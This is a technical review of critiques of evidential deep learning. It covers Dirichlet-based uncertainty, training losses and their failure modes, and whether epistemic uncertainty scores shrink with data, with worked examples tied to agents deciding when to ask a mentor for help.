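# Critiques of Evidential Deep Learning and of Splitting Uncertainty into Epistemic and Aleatoric Parts

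## Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and why they matter for asking for help

Evidential deep learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which one neural network outputs a distribution over possible predictions for each input, instead of a single prediction. Users treat the spread of this distribution as a measure of the model's ignorance, called epistemic uncertainty, and distinguish it from the randomness of whatever the network is predicting, called aleatoric uncertainty. Since 2022, several groups of researchers have disputed whether evidential networks measure epistemic uncertainty at all, and some doubt that any formula can cleanly divide a prediction's uncertainty into the two parts.

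The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters most to a system that can do something about its ignorance. One example is an agent that, at each step, can either choose an action itself or defer to a mentor, meaning a human or another system that its designers already trust. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent of this kind and remark that many "ask for help" algorithms consult a mentor under conditions that correspond to some form of uncertainty. The difficulty is deciding which form should prompt the agent to ask. A common proposal is that it should ask when its epistemic uncertainty is high and act alone when only noise remains. *The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025) applies this idea to agents built on language models. The agent keeps a probability distribution for its belief in each proposition,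 takes the variance as its epistemic uncertainty, and treats high variance as its motive to interact. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), which describes an agent that explores only by deferring to a mentor, reports that the question of when to defer "proves to be a surprisingly delicate design choice".

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the true outcome probabilities given the input. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what those probabilities are, and more data should reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may find both answers equally likely, as with the coin, but a dictionary removes the doubt about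 the word and nothing comparable exists for the toss. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives an example involving an agent. A designer who does not know which arcade game the agent will face has epistemic uncertainty about the game's dynamics, whereas the shape of the next piece in Tetris stays unpredictable even to someone who knows the game's probabilities.

If the agent has to answer immediately, the source of its doubt may not matter, because at 50% the best bet is the same for the coin and for the word. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often argue this way. The argument is no longer convincing once the agent can refuse, delay or gather information. If the agent asked whenever its total uncertainty passed some threshold, it would consult the mentor on every toss of a coin it knew to be fair, and a mentor who also knew only that the coin was fair could not help.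 If it asked based on epistemic uncertainty instead, it would ask about "kichwa" once.

### Distributions over distributions

A first-order distribution is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as 70% cat and 30% dog. Ordinary classifiers output one of these for each input. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) explains that such a learner commits fully to a single hypothesis, so it can express only aleatoric uncertainty. The 70% could be based on thousands of pictures of ambiguous animals or on only three pictures, and the output would look the same.

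A second-order distribution makes room for the difference. It is a probability distribution over first-order distributions, and it expresses doubt about which of them is right. With $K$ classes the standard choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per class, its concentrations $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$. Write $\theta=(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K)$ for a first-order distribution and $S=\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_K$ for the total concentration. Then

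$$p(\theta)\ \propto\ \prod_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k^{\alpha_k-1},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\theta_k]=\frac{\alpha_k}{S}.$$

The ratios between concentrations determine the average prediction, and their sum determines how tightly the distribution clusters around that average. The concentrations also behave like counts. Starting from $\alpha_k=1$ for every class makes all first-order distributions equally probable. When labels are then drawn from the true distribution, exact Bayesian updating adds 1 to $\alpha_k$ each time class $k$ appears. For two classes, the Dirichlet reduces to the Beta distribution, Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$.

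Turning a second-order distribution $Q$ into numbers takes one more ingredient. The Shannon entropy of a first-order distribution, $H(\theta)=-\sum_k\theta_k\log_2\theta_k$, measures in bits how unpredictable the outcome is: 0 for a certain outcome, 1 for a fair coin. The usual recipe starts from the averaged prediction $\bar\theta=\mathbb{E}_Q[\theta]$ and splits its entropy:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar\theta)}_{\text{total}}\;=\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[H(\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}\;+\;\underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

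The middle term is the average over $Q$ of the entropy that remains once $\theta$ is fixed. Fixing $\theta$ removes all doubt about which candidate is right, so the remaining entropy is pure noise, and the average is needed because the true $\theta$ is unknown. The remainder is the mutual information between the outcome $Y$ and the unknown probabilities, which is how much one observed outcome is expected to reveal about $\theta$. It also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another) of the candidates from their average, so it is zero when all candidates agree. The identity is a theorem of information theory, but whether its terms deserve the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" is disputed, and the objections go well beyond the coin example.

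### The exact Bayesian coin

A coin of unknown bias illustrates these quantities in a case where they can be computed exactly. Before any toss, the belief about the probability of heads is Beta(1,1), which is flat. After 49 heads and 49 tails, it is Beta(50,50), which is narrowly peaked at one half. Under both beliefs, the probability of heads on the next toss is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit.

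The split distinguishes a flat belief from a concentrated one. For the flat belief, the expected entropy is $-2\int_0^1\theta\ln\theta\,d\theta=\tfrac12$ nat, or 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits of mutual information. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) gives the same two values. For any symmetric belief Beta$(n,n)$, the expected entropy is $\tfrac1{n+1}+\tfrac1{n+2}+\dots+\tfrac1{2n}$ nats. At $n=50$ this is 0.993 bits, so the mutual information is only 0.007 bits.

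| Belief | Heads and tails seen | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| Beta(6,6) | 5 and 5 | 1 | 0.942 | 0.058 |
| Beta(50,50) | 49 and 49 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Beta(500,500) | 499 and 499 | 1 | 0.9993 | 0.0007 |

For large $n$ the epistemic term is close to $0.36/n$ bits, so ten times as many tosses reduce it to about a tenth. The variance of the belief, which *The Silent Scholar Problem* uses as its signal, falls in much the same way, from 0.083 for the flat belief to 0.0025 for Beta(50,50). An agent with the rule "ask if the mutual information exceeds 0.05 bits" would ask at the start but not after six heads and six tails, though the next toss would be just as unpredictable. The epistemic term falls because a single observation moves the belief less as tosses accumulate. One head moves the flat belief's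 prediction from 50% to 67%, but moves Beta(50,50)'s prediction only from 50% to 50.5%.

The example meets two requirements that *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) draws from the definitions of the two uncertainties. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink toward zero as observations accumulate. Aleatoric uncertainty should be a fixed property of the true label distribution, so it should not depend on the settings of the method that estimates it.

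Even exact inference satisfies both demands only in a certain sense. Shen and colleagues ask for a steady decline, but a surprising observation can raise the mutual information. After 19 heads in a row the belief is Beta(20,1) and the epistemic term is 0.0290 bits; if the next toss is a tail, it rises slightly, to 0.0301. Its average over the possible outcomes of the next toss does fall. The aleatoric estimate also changes, although the true value is fixed. With a fair coin it rises from 0.72 towards 1. With a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, whose true entropy is 0.469 bits, it falls. After 90 heads in 100 tosses the total is 0.493, of which 0.486 is aleatoric and 0.007 epistemic. Starting from a different belief, such as Beta(10,10), would change the early figures, but the effect would fade with more tosses. So the reasonable standard for a learned method is that its epistemic score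 tends to zero on familiar inputs, and its aleatoric score tends to a value that the designer's choices do not affect.

A coin toss has no input, but a classifier usually gets one it has never seen, so it must rely on evidence from similar cases. An out-of-distribution input, such as a photograph of a lorry shown to a cat-and-dog classifier, is unlike those in the training data, so there is little such evidence. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) write in *JUCAL* that, without strong prior knowledge, one would expect epistemic uncertainty to be higher far from the training data and lower where training examples are dense. If a designer knew that the true relation was linear, however, confident extrapolation in some directions would be justified. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add a harder case, in which someone may swap the coin between tosses. Past tosses then give little information about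 the next one, and the uncertainty itself becomes difficult or impossible to assess.

### How the split entered deep learning

Engineers and statisticians distinguished the two uncertainties well before neural networks became popular. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) did much to bring the distinction into deep learning. Kendall and Gal began with failures such as a fatal crash in May 2016, in which a driver-assistance system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They argued that a system able to assign high uncertainty to that error might have made a better decision.

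Their method places a probability distribution over the network's weights, in keeping with the Bayesian picture, and approximates it by dropout, which switches off a random part of the network. Running the same input through the network $T$ times with different parts switched off gives $T$ predictions $\hat y_t$. For a numerical target such as the depth of a pixel, each pass also outputs a noise variance $\hat\sigma_t^2$. The total variance is then approximately

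$$\operatorname{Var}(y)\approx\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t\hat y_t^2-\Big(\frac1T\sum_t\hat y_t\Big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t\hat\sigma_t^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

The epistemic part is the disagreement between passes, and it disappears when they all give the same answer. The network learns the noise variance without labels for it. Training minimises $(y-\hat y)^2/2\hat\sigma^2+\tfrac12\log\hat\sigma^2$, so the network can reduce the penalty for a large error by predicting a large variance, but this increases the logarithmic term.

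Kendall and Gal found gains of 1–3% over non-Bayesian baselines on image tasks. In one street scene, aleatoric uncertainty was high along object boundaries and for distant objects, and epistemic uncertainty was high on pixels that were hard to interpret. They concluded that with very large datasets, modelling aleatoric uncertainty is the most effective choice, because the data have already removed most of the epistemic uncertainty. But they also concluded that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs from outside the training data. Those inputs are among the most important for an agent deciding when to ask for help.

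One can also get several predictions by training an ensemble, a set of networks with different random starting points, and putting their outputs into the entropy formula. Heiss and colleagues compare the possible results to a patient consulting several doctors. If every doctor says the case is too unclear to diagnose, the uncertainty is aleatoric; if each is confident but they contradict one another, it is epistemic. The averaged diagnosis can be identical in both cases. Ensembles take a lot of computation, however, and Wimmer and colleagues note that in practice they rarely exceed five to ten networks, which approximates the second-order distribution only coarsely. Evidential networks are designed to reproduce the behaviour of the Bayesian coin in a single pass through a single network.

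### What counts as noise

The definitions above assume a fixed set of input features, and changing those features moves the boundary between the two uncertainties. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw two classes that overlap when the learner sees one feature and separate completely when it sees a second. The uncertainty in the overlap was aleatoric, and the extra feature removed it. Heiss and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area alone. Many houses with the same price and area differ in whether they sell in that time, and more examples won't change that, but adding the location explains much of the difference.

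Adding a feature gives the learner a harder function to fit, which typically takes more data, so epistemic uncertainty tends to rise. Aleatoric uncertainty can also rise for individual cases. A flat of 1,000 square feet listed at 10 million dollars looks almost certain not to sell, but learning that it is a Park Avenue penthouse may bring the probability of a sale closer to one half, which raises the aleatoric uncertainty for that flat. The word "data" can also be ambiguous. Heiss and colleagues point out that in hospital records, one can treat either each patient or each measurement as one observation. The uncertainty that more frequent measurement would remove is aleatoric if each patient is an observation and epistemic if each measurement is.

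The choice of model class has a similar effect. If only linear models are fitted to a strongly non-linear problem, they may agree on a poor prediction, and an ensemble will then attribute the error to noise. Heiss and colleagues regard this as a minor inconsistency because it vanishes with a sufficiently expressive model. For large neural networks, that is a fair reply about approximation error, but it does not address the dependence on features. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, accordingly describe the split of predictive entropy as a modelling convention, not an intrinsic property of the data.

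The convention matters in practice for an agent that can ask a mentor for help. A mentor who can see the house's location can resolve uncertainty that is aleatoric given the agent's inputs. The agent could therefore do better by asking even if it knew the exact probabilities given its inputs and had no epistemic uncertainty left.

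## How an evidential network turns one prediction into an uncertainty estimate

A new image has no labels to count the way we counted tosses in the coin example, so an evidential network has to estimate from the image what the counts would be. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) set out the design that later papers treat as classical. The design keeps the body of an ordinary network and changes its last step and its training loss.

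### From logits to vacuity

A network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes has a last layer that outputs one number per class for each image. These numbers, called logits, can be positive or negative. An ordinary classifier turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. If the logits are 6 for cat, 1 for dog and −2 for fox, softmax gives cat a probability of 99.3%.

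The evidential network instead applies a function that never returns a negative number, and treats the results as the evidence $e_k$ for each class. Sensoy and colleagues used ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Adding 1 to each value gives the concentrations $\alpha_k$, and their total $S$ gives both the average prediction and the vacuity $u=K/S$:

$$o=(6,1,-2)\;\to\;e=(6,1,0)\;\to\;\alpha=(7,2,1)\;\to\;\bar\theta=(0.7,\,0.2,\,0.1),\quad u=\tfrac{3}{10}.$$

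The network therefore outputs a 70% probability of cat and an epistemic score of 0.3. The score comes from subjective logic, a formal theory that lets a person assign part of their belief to the whole set of possibilities, meaning "I do not know". Each class receives a belief of $e_k/S$, here 0.6, 0.1 and 0. The remaining 0.3 is the vacuity, which is the epistemic score.

Vacuity depends only on $S$, so it measures the amount of evidence regardless of which classes the evidence favors. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) illustrates three-class outputs with the same two contrasts, one between a dominant class and balanced classes, and the other between certain and uncertain outputs. The table adds the mutual information for comparison.

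| Concentrations | Average prediction | Vacuity | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1 | 0.383 |
| (7, 2, 1) | 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.30 | 0.127 |
| (70, 20, 10) | 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.03 | 0.014 |
| (30, 30, 30) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.033 | 0.016 |

The first and last rows have the same average prediction and differ as the untested coin differs from the well-tested one.

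The separation has limits because the network adds 1 to the evidence for every class. A three-class network can predict cat with 99% probability only if the concentration for cat is at least 198, which makes the vacuity 0.015 or less. With 100 classes, the same prediction requires a concentration of at least 9,801. A very confident prediction therefore always has low vacuity, even if the network has seen few similar images. Vacuity also depends on the number of classes. Forty units of evidence for one class give a vacuity of 0.2 with ten classes, an example from Sensoy and colleagues, but 0.07 with three.

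Later networks often replace ReLU with softplus, $\log(1+\exp(o_k))$, or with the exponential, $\exp(o_k)$. For the logits above, the vacuity is 0.30 with ReLU, 0.29 with softplus and 0.007 with the exponential. These figures show that a unit of evidence has no fixed meaning, but they do not rank the functions, because training would produce different logits with each one. Gillis and Trappenberg list the difficulty of calibrating the evidence scale as a known weakness of these methods.

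### The losses

A training label gives an image's class, such as "cat", but not how much evidence the image contains, so the loss has to train the network to output concentrations using class labels alone. Let $Q$ be the Dirichlet distribution that the network outputs for an image, let $y$ be the correct class, and let $y_k$ be 1 if $k = y$ and 0 otherwise.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, distinguish two ways of scoring $Q$ against a label. An inner loss averages the candidate predictions first and scores the average. An outer loss scores every candidate and then averages the scores. For the logarithmic loss, the two are

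$$\underbrace{-\log\mathbb{E}_Q[\theta_y]=\log S-\log\alpha_y}_{\text{inner}}\qquad\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[-\log\theta_y]=\psi(S)-\psi(\alpha_y)}_{\text{outer}}$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. If the photograph shows a cat, the concentrations (7, 2, 1) cost 0.357 under the inner loss and 0.379 under the outer one. Multiplying the concentrations by ten leaves the inner loss at 0.357, because the average prediction has not changed, while the outer loss falls to 0.359. The inner loss is thus indifferent to the spread of $Q$ once the average is fixed, and the outer loss favours a narrower $Q$. Under either loss, a separate penalty has to keep the distribution wide. Of the sixteen methods that Jürgens and colleagues tabulate, ten use outer losses, mostly for classification, and six use inner losses, mostly for regression.

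If the concentrations are $\exp(o_k)$, without the added 1, the average prediction equals the softmax output and the inner logarithmic loss is the usual cross-entropy, so training with an inner loss can be very close to ordinary training. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) proposes a simplified framework that includes the softmax classifier.

Three losses cover most evidential classifiers. Let $F$ be the flat Dirichlet, with every concentration equal to 1, and $T_y$ a sharp target Dirichlet, with concentration $1+c$ for the correct class, where $c$ is large, and 1 for the rest. Then, up to details explained below,

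$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{squared}}&=\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\sum_k (y_k-\theta_k)^2\Big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde Q\,\|\,F)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{log}}&=\mathbb{E}_Q[-\log\theta_y]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,F)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}&=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,T_y)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q_{x'}\,\|\,F)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

Sensoy and colleagues tried the inner and outer logarithmic losses and settled on the squared error, because the logarithmic ones gave excessively high belief to some classes and trained less stably. They left the reason to future work. The squared error has a convenient closed form:

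$$\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\sum_k (y_k-\theta_k)^2\Big]=\sum_k\Big(y_k-\frac{\alpha_k}{S}\Big)^2+\sum_k\frac{\alpha_k(S-\alpha_k)}{S^2(S+1)}.$$

The first sum measures the error of the average prediction, and the second is the variance of $Q$. For the cat photograph they are 0.14 and 0.042. Sensoy and colleagues prove that for each class the variance term is smaller than the error term, so fitting the label takes priority. They also prove that adding evidence for the correct class always reduces the error.

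The penalty applies only to misleading evidence, meaning evidence for the wrong classes. $\tilde Q$ is $Q$ with the concentration of the correct class reset to 1, so (7, 2, 1) becomes (1, 2, 1), and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the flat Dirichlet is 0.27. If the photograph had shown a dog, $\tilde Q$ would have been (7, 1, 1) and the divergence 1.73. The penalty should remove all evidence from an image that the network cannot classify, leaving a vacuity of 1. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, because a strong penalty at the start could push misclassified images to the flat distribution before the network has learned to classify them.

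The outer logarithmic loss usually applies the penalty to all of $Q$, including the evidence for the correct class. Some authors instead subtract $\lambda$ times the entropy of $Q$, which is equivalent because the flat Dirichlet has constant density, so the divergence from it equals the negative entropy plus a constant. The name "evidential deep learning" covers several of these combinations. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), for example, combines softplus evidence with the expected logarithmic loss and the penalty on misleading evidence.

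The third loss belongs to prior networks, which also train on a supplied set of unusual inputs $x'$ and pull the output for those towards the flat distribution. The first version used the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(T_y\|Q)$, and needed an extra term to classify accurately. With the direction shown above, the part that concerns ordinary data is the second loss in another form. Writing out the divergence gives

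$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,T_y)=c\,\mathbb{E}_Q[-\log\theta_y]-h(Q)+\text{constant},$$

where $h$ is the entropy, and dividing by $c$ gives the logarithmic loss with an entropy penalty of weight $\lambda=1/c$. Shen and colleagues prove this equivalence and conclude that the different motivations behind the losses, such as variational inference or Bayesian belief updating, mattered little. It also means that choosing $\lambda$ amounts to choosing how sharp a Dirichlet the network should output for a labelled image, whatever the size of the dataset.

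### The case for the method

The strongest argument for evidential networks is that they need little computation. A single pass through a network that differs from a standard one only at the end gives both uncertainties in closed form, without sampling. The design should also give high uncertainty on unusual inputs, because an image that contains none of the patterns the network has learned should produce little evidence for any class. Softmax probabilities can't represent this lack of evidence. If the logits are −1 for cat, −3 for dog and −2 for fox, softmax still gives cat 67%, while a ReLU evidential network outputs the flat distribution and a vacuity of 1.

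Jürgens and colleagues point out that detecting unusual inputs or choosing which examples to label requires only that less familiar inputs receive higher uncertainty scores. Supporters can therefore defend these uses without claiming that the score measures ignorance in any absolute sense.

The 2018 experiments seemed to support this. Sensoy and colleagues trained a small image network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and reached 99.3% accuracy, against 99.1% to 99.5% for six alternatives that included dropout, an ensemble and Bayesian networks. On five of the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, their network reached 83%, compared with 76% for the standard network, 79% for the ensemble and 84% for the best alternatives. When they rotated an image of the digit 1, the softmax network confidently classified it as a 2 and later as a 5, while the evidential network's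 uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

They then showed the digit networks pictures of letters, and the photograph networks the five categories left out of training. Both times, the evidential network's predictions were closer to an even spread over the classes than the other networks' predictions were. The evidential network also became more uncertain when it was wrong about adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. Dropout kept more of its accuracy on these images but stayed overconfident.

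These comparisons are weaker evidence for the epistemic score than they appear. To treat all methods alike, Sensoy and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the average prediction, which reflects total uncertainty and does not use vacuity. They used vacuity in a separate test, in which accuracy on the remaining images rose to 100% as they rejected more of the uncertain ones.

The results have not carried over well to larger problems. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on ImageNet, a large photo dataset, using a standard 50-layer network. When each method could abstain on the images with its highest uncertainty estimates, the evidential network did consistently worse than a single ordinary classifier. It was also among the worst at detecting images far from the training data. Abstaining is similar to an agent handing a decision to a mentor, so the first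 result counts against using these networks for deferral without further changes.

### Training images with no evidence

Evidential networks can do poorly on harder problems partly because of how they are trained. In *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, Pandey and Yu (2023) trained an evidential classifier with ReLU and the squared-error loss on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. It reached 36% accuracy, almost 40 percentage points below a softmax network. They attributed the gap to images for which the network outputs no evidence.

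Training changes a network's weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss. By the chain rule, the gradient for logit $o_k$ is a product:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_k}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_k}\cdot\frac{\partial e_k}{\partial o_k}.$$

The second factor is 0 for ReLU when the logit is negative. It is $1/(1+\exp(-o_k))$ for softplus and $\exp(o_k)$ for the exponential, and both tend to 0 as the logit becomes very negative. So if every class has zero evidence, meaning the network is maximally uncertain about a training image, the whole gradient vanishes whatever the label is and the network learns nothing from that image.

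Suppose the image with logits (−1, −3, −2) is labelled dog. The softmax gradient on the dog logit is −0.91, which pushes that logit strongly upwards. Under the inner logarithmic loss, the evidential gradient is 0 with ReLU, −0.032 with softplus and −0.033 with the exponential. Only ReLU gives exactly zero evidence at ordinary logits, so with the other two functions learning slows severely but does not stop completely. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, describe a "learning-freeze" in which gradients become extremely small.

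Pandey and Yu demonstrated the fault with four handwritten digits as training data. A softmax network soon classified all four correctly. The ReLU evidential network learned two and then stopped, with the evidence for the other two stuck at zero. The penalty on misleading evidence cannot help, because it never raises the evidence for the correct class. It can also push misclassified images towards the region where learning stops.

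Removing the penalty is not a good solution either. Pandey and colleagues found that without it, vacuity stayed low even as they strengthened an adversarial attack, so the network was confidently wrong. A stronger penalty raised vacuity on attacked images but lowered accuracy.

Their remedy, which Pandey and Yu introduced in 2023, adds a term that raises the evidence for the correct class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cor}}=-u\,\log(\alpha_y-1),$$

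with the vacuity $u$ held constant when computing the gradient. With exponential evidence, $\log(\alpha_y-1)$ is just the correct class's logit, so the term contributes a gradient of $-u$. This is −1 when there is no evidence and fades as evidence accumulates. For the dog image it adds −0.84 to the −0.033, which nearly restores the softmax gradient. Pandey and Yu measured the effect on CIFAR-100 for each loss, with these test accuracies in percent:

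| Loss | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Exponential with the new term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 31.5 | 15.7 | 43.0 | 75.7 |
| Outer logarithmic | 68.6 | 74.4 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| Inner logarithmic | 61.3 | 74.5 | 76.1 | 76.4 |

The new term greatly improves training with the squared-error loss, which Sensoy and colleagues had preferred. Pandey and Yu say this loss trains poorly when there are many classes because it can never exceed 2. With the logarithmic losses, most of the gain comes from changing the evidence function, and the new term adds only a few tenths of a point.

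Pandey and Yu tested the harder case of a strong penalty, $\lambda=1$, with the inner logarithmic loss. They counted how many of the 50,000 training images had an average evidence per class of at most 0.01. The count was 50,000 with ReLU, 29,483 with softplus, 48,318 with the exponential and 30 with the new term. The exponential did worse than softplus, although its gradient is larger at any negative logit. The difference is a factor of $1+\exp(o_k)$, which is close to 1 for very negative logits, so the larger gradient helps little with the images that have the least evidence.

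The 2025 paper extends the remedy to other evidence functions by writing the term in the logit itself, as $-u\,o_y$, and applying it only when $o_y$ is negative. It also proposes a new evidence function that is exponential for negative logits and linear for positive ones, which keeps evidence from exploding. In averages over three runs, the term raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 75.6% to 76.1% with softplus and from 75.8% to 76.0% with the exponential. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 90.3% to 90.6% with softplus and from 90.0% to 90.6% with the exponential.

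The uncertainty scores improved less than the accuracy did. Pandey and Yu used photographs of house numbers as unusual inputs for their CIFAR-100 networks and computed the probability that such a photograph receives a higher uncertainty score than an ordinary input. It was 0.867 for a softmax network scored by its highest probability, 0.743 for ReLU evidence, 0.880 for exponential evidence and 0.883 with the new term. Well-trained evidential networks beat softmax by less than 0.02 in this test, and the new term added only 0.003.

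The repair also did not make the probabilities trustworthy. Pandey and colleagues found that, under the strong penalty, CIFAR-100 accuracy fell to 34.3% for the unrepaired network but stayed at about 70% for the repaired one. Yet the calibration error, the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy, was 1.6% for the unrepaired network and 26.4% for the repaired one. The unrepaired network's error was low only because it gave nearly uniform predictions for many images. The repaired network's error was high because it was severely underconfident, a problem Pandey and colleagues leave open.

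*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) describes two other repairs. Re-EDL replaces the added 1 with an adjustable weight, and F-EDL replaces the Dirichlet with a more flexible distribution. The paper itself proposes a strict upper bound on the evidence a network can output. Each repair changes the uncertainty estimate that an agent would compare with its threshold for asking, even when the training data stay the same.

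## Why evidential uncertainty does not shrink with more data

More training data should lower a network's epistemic score, as more tosses lowered it for the coin. Shen and colleagues proved that the common classification losses push the output towards a Dirichlet distribution whose total concentration depends only on the number of classes and the regularisation weight $\lambda$. The designer fixes both before training, so these losses do not push the score down as the data grows.

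### The distribution that the loss prefers

Suppose that blurred photographs of a certain kind turn out to show cats 70% of the time, dogs 20% and foxes 10%, so that their true label distribution is $\eta=(0.7,\,0.2,\,0.1)$. Take the outer logarithmic loss with the penalty on the whole of $Q$. A network that outputs $Q$ for these photographs has the average loss

$$L(Q)=-\sum_k\eta_k\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\log\theta_k]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,F).$$

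Both terms are averages over $Q$, so they fit inside a single logarithm:

$$L(Q)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log\frac{Q(\theta)}{F(\theta)\prod_k\theta_k^{\eta_k/\lambda}}\right]=\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^\star)+\text{constant}.$$

The flat density $F$ is constant, so the denominator has the shape of a Dirichlet density with concentrations $1+\eta_k/\lambda$. That Dirichlet is $Q^\star$, and its normalising factor goes into the constant. A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the loss is lowest when the network outputs

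$$Q^\star=\mathrm{Dir}\!\left(1+\frac{\eta_1}{\lambda},\dots,1+\frac{\eta_K}{\lambda}\right),\qquad S=K+\frac1\lambda,\qquad u=\frac{K\lambda}{1+K\lambda}.$$

The general theorem of Shen and colleagues covers any prior and any likelihood. This Dirichlet is the special case for class labels, and it does not depend on the number of training examples.

| $\lambda$ | Concentrations | Average prediction | Vacuity | Mutual information (bits) | Aleatoric score (bits) |
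|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.7, 1.2, 1.1) | 42.5%, 30%, 27.5% | 0.75 | 0.302 | 1.256 |
| 0.1 | (8, 3, 2) | 61.5%, 23.1%, 15.4% | 0.23 | 0.103 | 1.232 |
| 0.01 | (71, 21, 11) | 68.9%, 20.4%, 10.7% | 0.029 | 0.014 | 1.169 |
| 0.001 | (701, 201, 101) | 69.9%, 20.0%, 10.1% | 0.003 | 0.001 | 1.158 |

Exact Bayesian updating from a flat prior would also give (8, 3, 2) after ten labels in these proportions. After a hundred labels it would give (71, 21, 11), and further labels would keep adding to the counts. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the network's target stays at (8, 3, 2) whether the training set holds ten such photographs or ten million, as if there were always $1/\lambda$ labels.

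The sample size drops out because the evidential loss adds a penalty for every training example. With $n$ labels there are $n$ penalties, so the balance between fitting the labels and keeping the predicted Dirichlet flat is the same for any $n$. Exact Bayesian updating instead combines one prior with all $n$ labels, which amounts to minimising $n$ label losses plus a single penalty of weight 1. The algebra above then gives concentrations of $1+n\eta_k$.

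The total $K+1/\lambda$ does not depend on $\eta$ either. At the optimum, a clear photograph and an ambiguous one have the same vacuity, and so do a cat breed with 10,000 training pictures and one with ten. Consider an agent that sorts images into three classes and asks its mentor whenever vacuity exceeds 0.1. At $\lambda=0.1$, the loss drives it to ask about every familiar image, no matter how many the mentor has already labelled. At $\lambda=0.01$, it would ask about none of them, even kinds it saw only a few times in training. The behavior changes at $\lambda=1/27$, regardless of what the agent knows.

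Supporters of evidential networks can again reply that many uses need only a ranking of inputs by uncertainty. The theorem weakens this reply for inputs that resemble the training data, because the loss assigns them all the same vacuity and so gives no reason to expect a useful ranking among them. The networks may still separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, so Shen and colleagues prefer to interpret the networks as detectors of unusual inputs.

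### The aleatoric score moves too

The last column of the table should read 1.157 bits in every row, because that is the entropy of $\eta$ and the true noise does not depend on $\lambda$. The error looks small for the blurred photographs but is much larger for clear ones. If a photograph certainly shows a cat, the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero, but the target at $\lambda=0.1$ is (11, 1, 1), which has an aleatoric score of 0.68 bits. The score falls to 0.15 bits at $\lambda=0.01$ and about 0.003 bits at $\lambda=0.0001$.

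As the weight $\lambda$ falls, the aleatoric score therefore approaches its true value, but the epistemic score approaches zero for every familiar input, even one with few training examples. A large $\lambda$ keeps the epistemic score away from zero but inflates the aleatoric score and flattens the prediction, as the 42.5% for cat in the first row shows. No fixed $\lambda$ gives an epistemic score that starts high and falls as labels accumulate.

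Shen and colleagues looked for both effects in trained networks. They drew training sets of different sizes from a real image dataset, trained evidential classifiers on each, and measured accuracy and average mutual information on a held-out test set. Accuracy rose as the training sets grew, but the mutual information stayed almost constant and never approached zero. In a second experiment they varied $\lambda$, and the aleatoric score changed with it. They found both patterns again on synthetic two-dimensional data drawn from Gaussian clusters.

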